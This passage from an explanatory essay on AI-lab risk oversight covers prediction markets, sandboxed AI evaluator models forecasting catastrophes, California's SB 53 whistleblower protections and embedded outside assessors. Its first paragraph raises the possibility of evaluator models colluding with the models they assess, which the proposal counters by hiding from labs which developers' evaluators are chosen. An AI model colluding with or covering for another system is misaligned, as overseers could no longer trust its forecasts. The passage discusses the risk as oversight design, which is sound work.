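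The evaluators would not trade for personal gain, so their forecasts avoid most of the legal problems in this section. Labs would still worry that a rival's model might read their code. Abaluck proposes running the evaluators in secure environments with no outbound network access, releasing only probabilities and sealed explanations. The agency would use models from several developers and hide from labs which ones it had chosen, partly to make it harder for evaluators to collude with the models they assess.

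It is uncertain whether the evaluators would forecast well enough. In June 2026, Abaluck compared AI and human results on ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting skill. The best language models had improved since 2024 and roughly matched the median public forecast, but they remained behind "superforecasters", people with exceptional records. The evaluators would have inside information that these models lacked. Before relying on the evaluators to forecast catastrophes, the agency would test them on frequent events, such as model releases and benchmark results. Insiders seem to have bet on much the same secrets on Polymarket.

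The staff markets would be a supplement, and employees would have to trade in them with their seed money. Staff could contribute information that an evaluator could not read, such as a doubt a colleague expressed over lunch. The proposal includes audits of the records and severe penalties for labs that hide evidence, but neither would uncover information that nobody wrote down.

If the contracts were conditional on continued development, staff trades would work badly as the trigger for a pause, because an employee whose purchase triggered one would get only a refund. It seems better to let the evaluators' forecasts trigger the pause and use the prices from staff trading as evidence for the regulator, who could order an inspection without voiding the contracts.

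The agency would also have to choose a threshold. Abaluck says a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a year clearly requires immediate action, but leaves lower thresholds to further analysis. One suggestion is to combine several forecasts by using the highest, but that could understate the total risk. If ten independent catastrophes each have a 2 per cent chance, the highest forecast is 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one is about 18 per cent.

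Even a correct forecast, if it assumes the lab's current plans, can show that some action is necessary but not whether the regulator should require better safeguards, delay release or stop training. Abaluck acknowledges that policymakers would ideally compare the risk under different interventions.

### Reporting a danger without trading

An employee who already has clear evidence of danger may not need a market to reveal it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some staff at frontier AI developers who report serious risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Unlike laws that cover only reports of lawbreaking, it also covers reports of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

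The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safeguards engineer would probably qualify, but a release manager might not. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An employee who expected a $100 million cyberattack would have to rely on some other protection. Placing a bet is not a protected form of disclosure.

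The deployment and safeguards insiders in the running example would have even less use for it, because neither knows a fact that gives reasonable cause to believe there is a danger. With suitable contracts, they could still trade on what they know.

When an employee does have enough evidence, though, a report is far more useful than a trade. The employee can hand over the test result, explain why it is alarming and answer questions. A regulator who saw only that the incident price had risen from 2 to 10 cents would have to work out why before knowing which model to restrict.

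Outside assessors can look for evidence that no employee has reported. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

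Such an assessor could solve the running example by asking the deployment team one question and the safeguards team another. No one would have to infer anything from a price, and it would not matter whether the signals were complements. The assessor could also ask to see the evidence. This seriously weakens the case for a market, because an organiser needs a list of who knows what to design good contracts, and an assessor with the same list can ask each person directly.

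But assessors can miss facts outside their scope or that nobody thinks to mention, and six people cannot interview everyone at a large lab each week. A market gives staff a reason to volunteer information and a way to express suspicions too weak for a formal report. If traders put the risk of an incident at 2 per cent and an employee has reason to think it is 4 per cent, a logarithmic market with stakes of $10,000 would pay the employee about $79 on average for correcting the price. The reward is small, but the employee would not need to persuade a manager to investigate.

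The assessors could run such a market themselves, or at least receive its prices in confidence. They would already have access to the records needed to settle many contracts, and a price change could help them decide which team to question next. If the price of a contract on a safeguards failure rose while the safeguards team continued to report good results, the assessors could ask for the underlying tests without first identifying the employee who traded. The assessors should not trade in the market themselves, since they could influence both the published findings and the settlement.
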